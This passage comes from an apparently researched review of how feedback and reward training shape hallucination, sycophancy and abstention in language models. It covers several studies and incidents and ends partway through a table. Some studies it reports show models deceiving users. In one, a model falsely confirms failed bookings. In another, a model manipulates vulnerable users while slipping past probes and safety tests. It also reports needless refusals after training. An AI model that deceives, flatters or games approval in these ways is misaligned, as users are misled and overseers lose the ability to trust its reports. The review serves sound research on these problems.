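Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent. Both versions made up evidence, but people found the evidence made up after RLHF more believable. In a question about open-access publishing, the model supported a wrong answer with apparent quotations about the economic benefits, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the "statistics" as a reason. Programs written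 after RLHF were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

A control experiment rewarded the models for correct answers. This training made them more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which depended on rewarding answers that merely looked right.

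Correctness stayed about the same after RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show that RLHF produces more false answers. RLHF mainly changed how easily people could detect the errors. The models also had to commit to an answer, so the experiment didn't test whether approval would have discouraged them from abstaining. Both models were small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

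Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from hidden states. A probe that had achieved an AUROC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did barely better than guessing on their model. The probe was built from the difference between the hidden states for "yes" and "no" in reply to "Are you a helpful AI?", not from programs labelled right or wrong. Its failure is therefore little evidence about whether a probe trained on errors would have worked.

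### Training on users' ratings

Paid raters can at least inspect a reply carefully, but users often can't see what a model has done and may give a thumbs-up before they discover a problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on ratings from users simulated by language models. The training repeatedly made well-rated conversations more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

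In one setting, the user wanted to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to avoid mentioning it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded, sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, and sometimes it carried on as if it had not yet tried to book.

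Unlike a model that invents a birthday, this model wasn't missing a fact, because the information that contradicted its false confirmation was in its context. That makes the confirmation look more like a lie than an honest mistake, although Williams and colleagues didn't measure what the model represented internally. Under the approval formula, bluffing earned more approval than admitting failure, even though the model had no chance of being right, because users caught almost none of the false claims before rating them and seldom approved an honest admission.

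A model can learn bad behaviour even if only a few users reward it. In a setting that resembled therapy, only 2% of the simulated users were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while it behaved appropriately with the rest. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect it.

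Two attempted remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure developers. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but in some settings the model being trained then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and they concede that some of the settings were unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what such ratings can teach a model, not how often real users give them. (User ratings were also part of the reward behind the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.)

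*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines whether training makes a model indifferent to the truth. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without caring whether they are true. The paper introduces a Bullshit Index to measure this indifference and a benchmark of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. It reports that RLHF makes the problem significantly worse. Asking models to reason step by step also increased some forms of bullshit, especially empty rhetoric and paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements.

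A model could become more indifferent to truth without losing any knowledge, if its claims came to depend less on what it had learned and more on what the listener wanted to hear. But a higher indifference index doesn't necessarily mean a higher hallucination rate, because an indifferent speaker can be right by luck, and a speaker can mislead using only true statements.

### When approval makes answers more truthful

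Some of the same experiments provide evidence that feedback training reduces falsehoods. Leng and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF raised Llama's accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 46.5% when the model answered directly but fell slightly when it wrote out its reasoning. Sharma and colleagues found that truthfulness made a reply more likely to be chosen in the preference data, though agreement with the user did too.

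Sharma and colleagues got different results when they applied Claude 2's reward model in two ways. With best-of-N sampling, a model writes several replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies increased to 32, the chosen ones became less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to adjust its feedback to the user's stated tastes. The starting models and the prompts also differed, so the experiment doesn't establish which difference mattered.

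Even where selecting among replies reduced sycophancy, a better judge would have reduced it further. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions, then used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of 4,096 replies. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% if a perfect judge of truth had selected them. The reward model chose more truthful replies when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation before scoring, so it could distinguish truth from flattery better than its ordinary scores suggested.

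Human preferences explain only some agreeable falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues observed sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, which points to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as partial causes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, following five families of open models through 13 versions, from base models to finished releases. Dropping an answer when the user objected was largely absent from the base models but present in every version with later training. These versions covered supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so models may learn the habit from example conversations before any reward training.

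Yao and colleagues also measured how firmly a model held its original answer. When the user's objection named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This is recent evidence that a model can have an internal signal without using it, since these models appear to have had a usable measure of their own certainty. It concerns behaviour after a challenge, though, and not a model's first answer.

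The approval formula suggests when feedback will favour accuracy. A model that always answers wins approval at a rate of

A = 1 − (1 − q)c.

If a model is right with probability *q* and raters catch a share *c* of its errors, raising accuracy by one percentage point increases approval by *c* points, and lowering the catch rate by one point increases it by 1 − *q* points. For a model that is right 10% of the time and faces raters who catch half its errors, ten more points of accuracy would add 5 points of approval, while lowering the catch rate by ten points would add 9. For a model that is right 90% of the time and faces raters who catch 80% of its errors, the same changes would add 8 points and 1 point. Raising accuracy adds more approval than lowering the catch rate when the share of errors that raters catch is larger than the share of answers that are wrong.

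This ignores how hard each improvement is to learn. A small model may be unable to learn the missing facts or skills during RLHF but able to learn a more confident style, which could explain why approval rose but correctness did not in the work by Wen and colleagues. If the model already produces the right answer in some of its samples, as in best-of-N sampling, the reward only has to favour that answer. Automatic checks can catch nearly every error on suitable tasks, which removes most of the gain from persuasion.

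The formula also requires *u*, the approval that raters give to abstentions, which these experiments don't measure. The refusals that Hosking and colleagues studied were failures to do feasible tasks, and the hedges in Zhou and colleagues' data usually accompanied an answer. To measure *u*, researchers could show raters honest abstentions alongside wrong answers to the same questions, with and without the means to check them. For now, the evidence that raters miss confident errors is much stronger than the evidence that they penalize an appropriate "I don't know".

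## Observations of deployed models

Most of the experiments on feedback used small models, and some replaced users with simulations. Developers of commercial chatbots train their models on the reactions of real users and publish error rates for the models they release. This evidence comes from systems in public use, but it was not designed to isolate the effect of a reward, and a new version of a model usually differs from the old one in several ways.

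### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

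OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

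An invented example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 5 points higher. If the two signals have weights of 80% and 20%, the candid reply leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 points. At 70% and 30%, it trails by 0.1 points, so training now favours flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the candid reply 2 points higher. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used.

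Several checks failed to stop the release. Results from OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did those from its A/B tests, which compare the behaviour of a small number of users trying the new version with that of other users. A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they probably shared a bias with the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

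The incident showed flattery, but OpenAI published no comparison of how often the two versions stated falsehoods. It also didn't report training the same model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so even their contribution to the flattery is the company's judgement rather than an experimental result.

OpenAI disclosed that it had until then used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches. It promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to hold back future releases.

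### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Meta has published a more detailed study of training on users' reactions, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether a new user was still active a week or two later.

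Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, raising the share of replies with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Its AUROC on later conversations was 0.85. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the heart reward. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

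| Weight of heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

An increase of 28% means only about 1.28 hearts per thousand replies instead of 1. Han and colleagues describe the training as maintaining helpfulness and safety, yet the helpfulness score fell by 16% at the higher weight. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The models also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said "bye" at every turn.

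The finding most relevant to hallucination is that the reward model seemed poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, even though the replies that typically received hearts included factual answers that users perceived as correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They report no factual accuracy for the trained models. A reward that doesn't depend on truth won't necessarily favour false answers, but it reduces the influence of any other reward that depends on truth. OpenAI suspected that its own combination of changes had a similar effect.

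The heart data also bear on *u*, the share of abstentions that people approve. The reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the training data reduced this bias only slightly. Most of these refusals were of unsafe requests, though, and someone who asks for a fact, such as the date of an event, may react differently to "I don't know". The result suggests that the simulated users who rarely rewarded a chatbot for admitting a failed booking were at least partly realistic, but the study doesn't establish how real users rate an admission of ignorance.

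### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Rates of factual error usually come from benchmarks and system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini using figures from the GPT-5 system card. The two models had almost the same accuracy on SimpleQA, but o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

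On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. Subtracting even 0.05 points for each error would put the newer model ahead, because the share of questions it answered wrongly was 49 percentage points lower. These two real products are an example of the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

The abstentions of gpt-5-thinking-mini, o4-mini's successor, don't look random. If o4-mini had answered only a random 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. The newer model answered 48% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It may have abstained mainly where it would have been wrong, which requires a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Or it may have been able to answer more questions correctly than o4-mini, and abstained on some of those. Making it answer every question would help distinguish these explanations. If its accuracy stayed near 22%,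 then it had abstained almost entirely on questions it would have got wrong.

That test still wouldn't show why the model learned to abstain. The two models belong to different generations, so a difference in their scores could come from a changed reward, new training data, a different base model or more examples of abstention in fine-tuning. The results came out a few months after OpenAI promised to let hallucination block a launch, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected.

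### How AA-Omniscience defines a hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models from many developers, measures both what models know and whether they refrain from guessing. Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The researchers also tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough.

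The models have no access to documents or the web. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

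If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies in these groups, in that order, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The index subtracts a point for each error, so a model that always abstains scores 0. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested.

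The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it did not get right. It is easily mistaken for the share of all answers that are wrong. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the highest of any model at the time, and The Decoder reported its hallucination rate as 86%. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of all the questions (86% of the remaining 43%).

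Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* shows this misreading. It divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.51 confident false answers for every correct one, but the right calculation is 37 divided by 57, or about 0.65. The article also claims that nobody outside the company can check how it defines hallucination, although Jackson and colleagues had published the formula five months earlier.

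Under this definition, a model's hallucination rate can also rise when it answers more questions correctly and makes no additional errors. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it later gives correct answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it gets 70 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10, so its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

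### Knowledge and restraint in newer models

The same thing has happened with real models. The table combines the figures for November 2025 and April 2026 with later ones from two Artificial Analysis sources, *AA-Omniscience*, a results page from September 2026, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version with 3,000 questions. The pages give only some of the numbers for each model. The rest are approximate and were calculated from the formulas, assuming that version 1.1 calculates its net score in the same way as the old index. All figures are percentages, and the last column excludes partial answers and abstentions.

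| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Right among right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | 42 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 | 54 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 | 74 |
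| Claude Fable 5.1 | Oct 2026 (v1.1) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 76 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Oct 2026 (v1.1) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 93 |

Between Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus and its Claude Fable 5.1 in September, the share of wrong answers fell from 31% to 24%, but the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 73%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Fable answered far more questions correctly, so this group shrank faster than its wrong answers did.

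A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower rate than GPT-5, but both models were right less than half the time when they gave a full answer, so users had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, and such a small model presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

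Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is more impressive. In October it answered about 5% of the questions wrong and 59% right, whereas Fable answered 22% wrong and 68% right. Which model is better depends on the penalty for errors. If each wrong answer loses L points, Fable scores 68 − 22L and Carbon about 59 − 5L, so Carbon scores higher when L is above about 0.53. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in October, at 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three, which implies that it got no more than about 49% of the questions right.

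The best index on this test rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its accuracy was at most 65%, so it was wrong on at most about 21% of the questions. The best models differ greatly in how often they guess. As with the two OpenAI models, the differences could come from how readily the models act on their uncertainty or from how well they detect it.

### What one leaderboard now rewards

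Artificial Analysis also gives abstention some weight in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, unlike most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

These weights imply a correctness threshold. Write *c* now for a model's accuracy and *h* for its hallucination rate, both as fractions. If the model answers one more question instead of abstaining, its combined score rises on average only when the chance *q* that the answer is right satisfies

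q > 1 / (3 − 2c − h).

For a model with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 50%, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 67%. Under accuracy scoring it would be zero, so this ranking gives developers a reason to discourage guessing. But the threshold varies oddly between models. It is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 105% for Claude Fable 5.1, a level no answer can reach. On these approximate figures, even an answer certain to be right would slightly lower Fable's combined score, because it would shrink the denominator of the hallucination rate. A fixed penalty for each error, as in the AA-Omniscience index, avoids this problem.

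How developers respond to the ranking is unknown. A company might lower its model's hallucination rate to gain a few points or because customers complain about false answers, and the published scores would be the same in either case.

### Instructions, documents and search

A hallucination rate applies only to the test that produced it. AA-Omniscience uses questions the researchers selected for difficulty, so its error rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. The researchers also instruct models to abstain when unsure, and the same models could rank differently on a benchmark without that instruction. Random variation is a smaller concern, since scores barely changed when Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times.

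Training on the test questions could also produce good scores without any general improvement. Artificial Analysis has released some questions and kept others private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. These results show little sign that models have learned the published answers.

Other tests use "hallucination" to mean a statement that is unfaithful to the documents a model is given. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, models write memos and other documents from a case file. One language model lists statements that seem to conflict with the file or have no basis in it, and another reviews each one. A single serious hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. The check excludes citations of statutes and case law, so a memo that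 cited an invented court decision could pass.

Web search also makes the comparison harder. OpenAI notes that some models get nearly 100% on SimpleQA, whereas the best of the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 got 71% without their consistency check. The near-perfect scores probably come from systems that could look up the answers. Such scores are useful for choosing a product, but they don't measure how much a model knows unaided or whether it would have invented an answer if the search had failed.

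A model's own knowledge still matters when it can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model may need to understand an acronym before it can search for it efficiently, and that a poorly calibrated model may search unnecessarily and fail to search when it should. A more informative experiment would be to ask a model a set of questions without search, then repeat them with search available and record when the model used it. If it searched mostly on the questions it had got wrong, it would be acting on some signal of what it didn't know, and researchers could learn this without asking it to abstain.

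## Rewards that make admitting uncertainty pay

Published scores for commercial models show that one release can abstain far more than another, but they don't show why. Researchers can find out by training the same model with different rewards.

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. The Decoder reports his example of a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to answer from what it has learned, but otherwise it teaches the model to answer without knowing. The people who write such examples usually can't tell which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has learned more facts.

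Schulman's remedy had two steps. Fine-tuning examples would show the model how to express doubt, question a premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning would then teach it when to do so. The second step needs a reward that reflects how much better one reply is than another. He pointed out that ordinary reward models, which learn only which of two replies people prefer, don't measure this well.

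Suppose a graded reward gives a plain answer 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, a hedged answer 0.5 if right and −0.25 if wrong, and "I don't know" 0. A model then gets the highest expected reward by abstaining when its chance of being right is below a third, hedging when that chance is between a third and 60%, and answering plainly when it is higher.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, to test the claim about fine-tuning. They asked the model each factual question with ten different prompts, and took the most likely answer and 16 random samples from every prompt. If none of these answers was right, they classified the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

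The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training as accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Removing the unknown facts from the training set then made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all of them, and they seriously reduced its accuracy. The table shows the percentage of test questions that two of the fine-tuned models answered correctly. "Well-known facts" are those for which the base model's most likely answer was right with every prompt.

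| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer right with some prompts | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes through unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions about well-known facts. Across all the training sets, accuracy roughly followed the formula

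accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where *k* and *u* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known one did good.

This supports Schulman's warning, but he claimed that a model learns to answer when it should abstain. Gekhman and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their result shows that learning new facts can disrupt the recall of old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises research closer to his claim, in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers in their fine-tuning data to examples they didn't know. If so, developers could change those answers to "I don't know", but they would first have to find out what each model doesn't know.

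### The hallucination tax

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own replies, so nobody has to supply answers that the model may not know. But if only right answers earn a reward, abstaining never does. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect by training four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then giving them questions with no answer.

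OpenAI's o3-mini produced some of these questions by altering ordinary problems. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The list must run to 69, and the erased number must be 7. The altered version omits the words "starting with 1", so many lists are possible. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

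All the prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones and rewarded models for declining those. Each cell below gives a percentage after ordinary training and then after training with the altered problems.

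| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Right, 2023 competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |

On four other maths tests, accuracy fell by at most five points. The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Making 50% of the training problems unanswerable lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from about 55% to 45%.

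The factual result is less impressive than it looks because the test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The reward also gave nothing for declining a problem that had an answer, however hard it was, so a model should decline when the chance that the problem has no answer is greater than the chance that its own answer is right. That mainly teaches it to spot defective questions rather than to notice when it lacks a fact. Some of the labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that only 87% of o3-mini's alterations had worked, so the training probably rewarded some needless refusals.

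### Making abstention neutral

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so abstaining scores better than being wrong on any question. As on a test that deducts one point for a wrong answer, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that is 30% likely to be right would earn −0.4 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

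The training samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose a group of ten contains three right answers, six wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is (3 − 6)/10 = −0.3, so the abstention, with a reward of 0, is above average and training encourages it. With six right and three wrong, the average is 0.3, and training discourages it. The group of answers thus provides an estimate of how reliably the model can answer the question, without the model having to state its confidence. This only works if the model abstains in some samples, because otherwise there is no abstention to reinforce.

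The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. They compared this reward with several alternatives. One rewarded only right answers and penalised everything else equally. Another, R-Tuning, used no reward; the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

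The table gives Llama's average percentages, first without and then with retrieved documents in the prompt. The abstention figures are 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, documents | Wrong, documents | Abstained, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
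| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

After fine-tuning on correct answers, the model never abstained, and its error rate without documents rose from 53% to 75%. This result is closer to Schulman's prediction than PaLM 2-S's loss of accuracy is. TruthRL cut errors by more than half while keeping nearly all of the original model's accuracy.

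TruthRL gave fewer right answers than the reward for right answers only, by 5.7 percentage points without documents and 7.8 with them. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, TruthRL scores higher when L is above about 0.13 without documents, or 0.27 with them. Most users would probably set L higher than that.

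Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *r*, answering is better when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with documents, Llama abstained more often as the reward rose, on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but they judged this by right answers minus wrong ones, a score that also counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6, ahead of 49.2 for the model trained with a reward of 0.

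Needless abstention can be much worse than these figures suggest. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama got 83.0% right before training. After R-Tuning on the factual questions, it declined 91.3% of the maths problems and got only 2.4% right. After TruthRL, it got 84.6% right and declined 2.7%. But reinforcement learning can also lead to needless abstention. *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, a post by the blogger kalomaze, describes an early run after which a model more often denied knowing real people. That run used an unbounded reward read from hidden states and an unbalanced mix of real and invented people.

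### Rewarding an accurate probability

An abstention hides a guess that a user might still find useful. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give an answer together with its confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = a − (c − a)²

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the average reward is

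q − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = q² − (c − q)².

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals *q*, so accurate confidence is always best. A model that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30%, 0 if it states 0%, and −0.4 if it states 100%. An answer with only a 20% chance of being right would earn at most 0.04, so the model should also give its best guess.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the penalty for inaccurate confidence, the model would earn −0.21 for the 30% guess, less than the 0 it would earn for an absurd answer at 0% confidence. Some other penalties fail even when combined with the reward for correctness. With the logarithmic penalty that forecasters often use, the same guess would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the absurd answer would still earn more.

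Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and trained separate models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and on 15,000 maths problems. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs. Answering normally required two of them, but the researchers had removed one or both from two thirds of the questions. Each cell in the table gives two results, the first from training with an ordinary reward for right answers and the second from training with RLCR.

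| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | Expected calibration error (points) | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 37 → 3 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.9 → 56.2 | 46 → 21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9 → 72.7 | 26 → 10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other tests | 52.5 → 50.9 | 49 → 25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. It also raised the AUROC, meaning that the model's confidence better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. By contrast, the corrected reward model that Leng and colleagues used mostly just lowered confidence across the board.

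The near-perfect calibration on HotpotQA is partly due to the test's design, because a model can learn to look for missing paragraphs. On the six other tests, which include factual questions without documents, the average calibration error was still 21 points. On some of these tests, when the researchers sampled several answers to one question, the confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%.

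After ordinary training, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer already gave some information about whether the answer was correct. On HotpotQA, this probability had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the confidence RLCR produced, although it was poorly calibrated. The same model's stated confidence did no better than guessing. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. After RLCR, the error was 9 points even without this analysis. The reward, more than the extra reasoning, seems to have made stated confidence informative.

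### Checking long replies against documents

These rewards need questions with known answers and a single verdict for each reply. Schulman had warned that long replies would be harder to score because they usually mix true and false statements. In an extreme case, a hundred lines of code might contain one error.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, scored replies against web pages instead of an answer key. They collected up to ten pages for each prompt, and a language model checked the whole reply against the most relevant passages. The reward was 1 if the checker found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

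An abstention also earns 1, since it contradicts nothing. The reward alone therefore sets a correctness threshold of 100%, and a model could maximise it by never answering. To prevent this, the training increases

reward − β × D,

where D measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The same penalty has to keep long replies informative. Adding a claim that is 50% likely to contradict the documents halves the chance of a reward, while leaving it out costs nothing. In one comparison, a β of 0.001 led to overly short replies, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this.

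The researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, which had already completed its usual training. The first column of results below gives the percentage of claims in long replies that another checker found unsupported. The second gives the percentage of short questions the model answered wrongly when it could abstain. The last gives its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of replies to open-ended requests.

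| Further training | Unsupported claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
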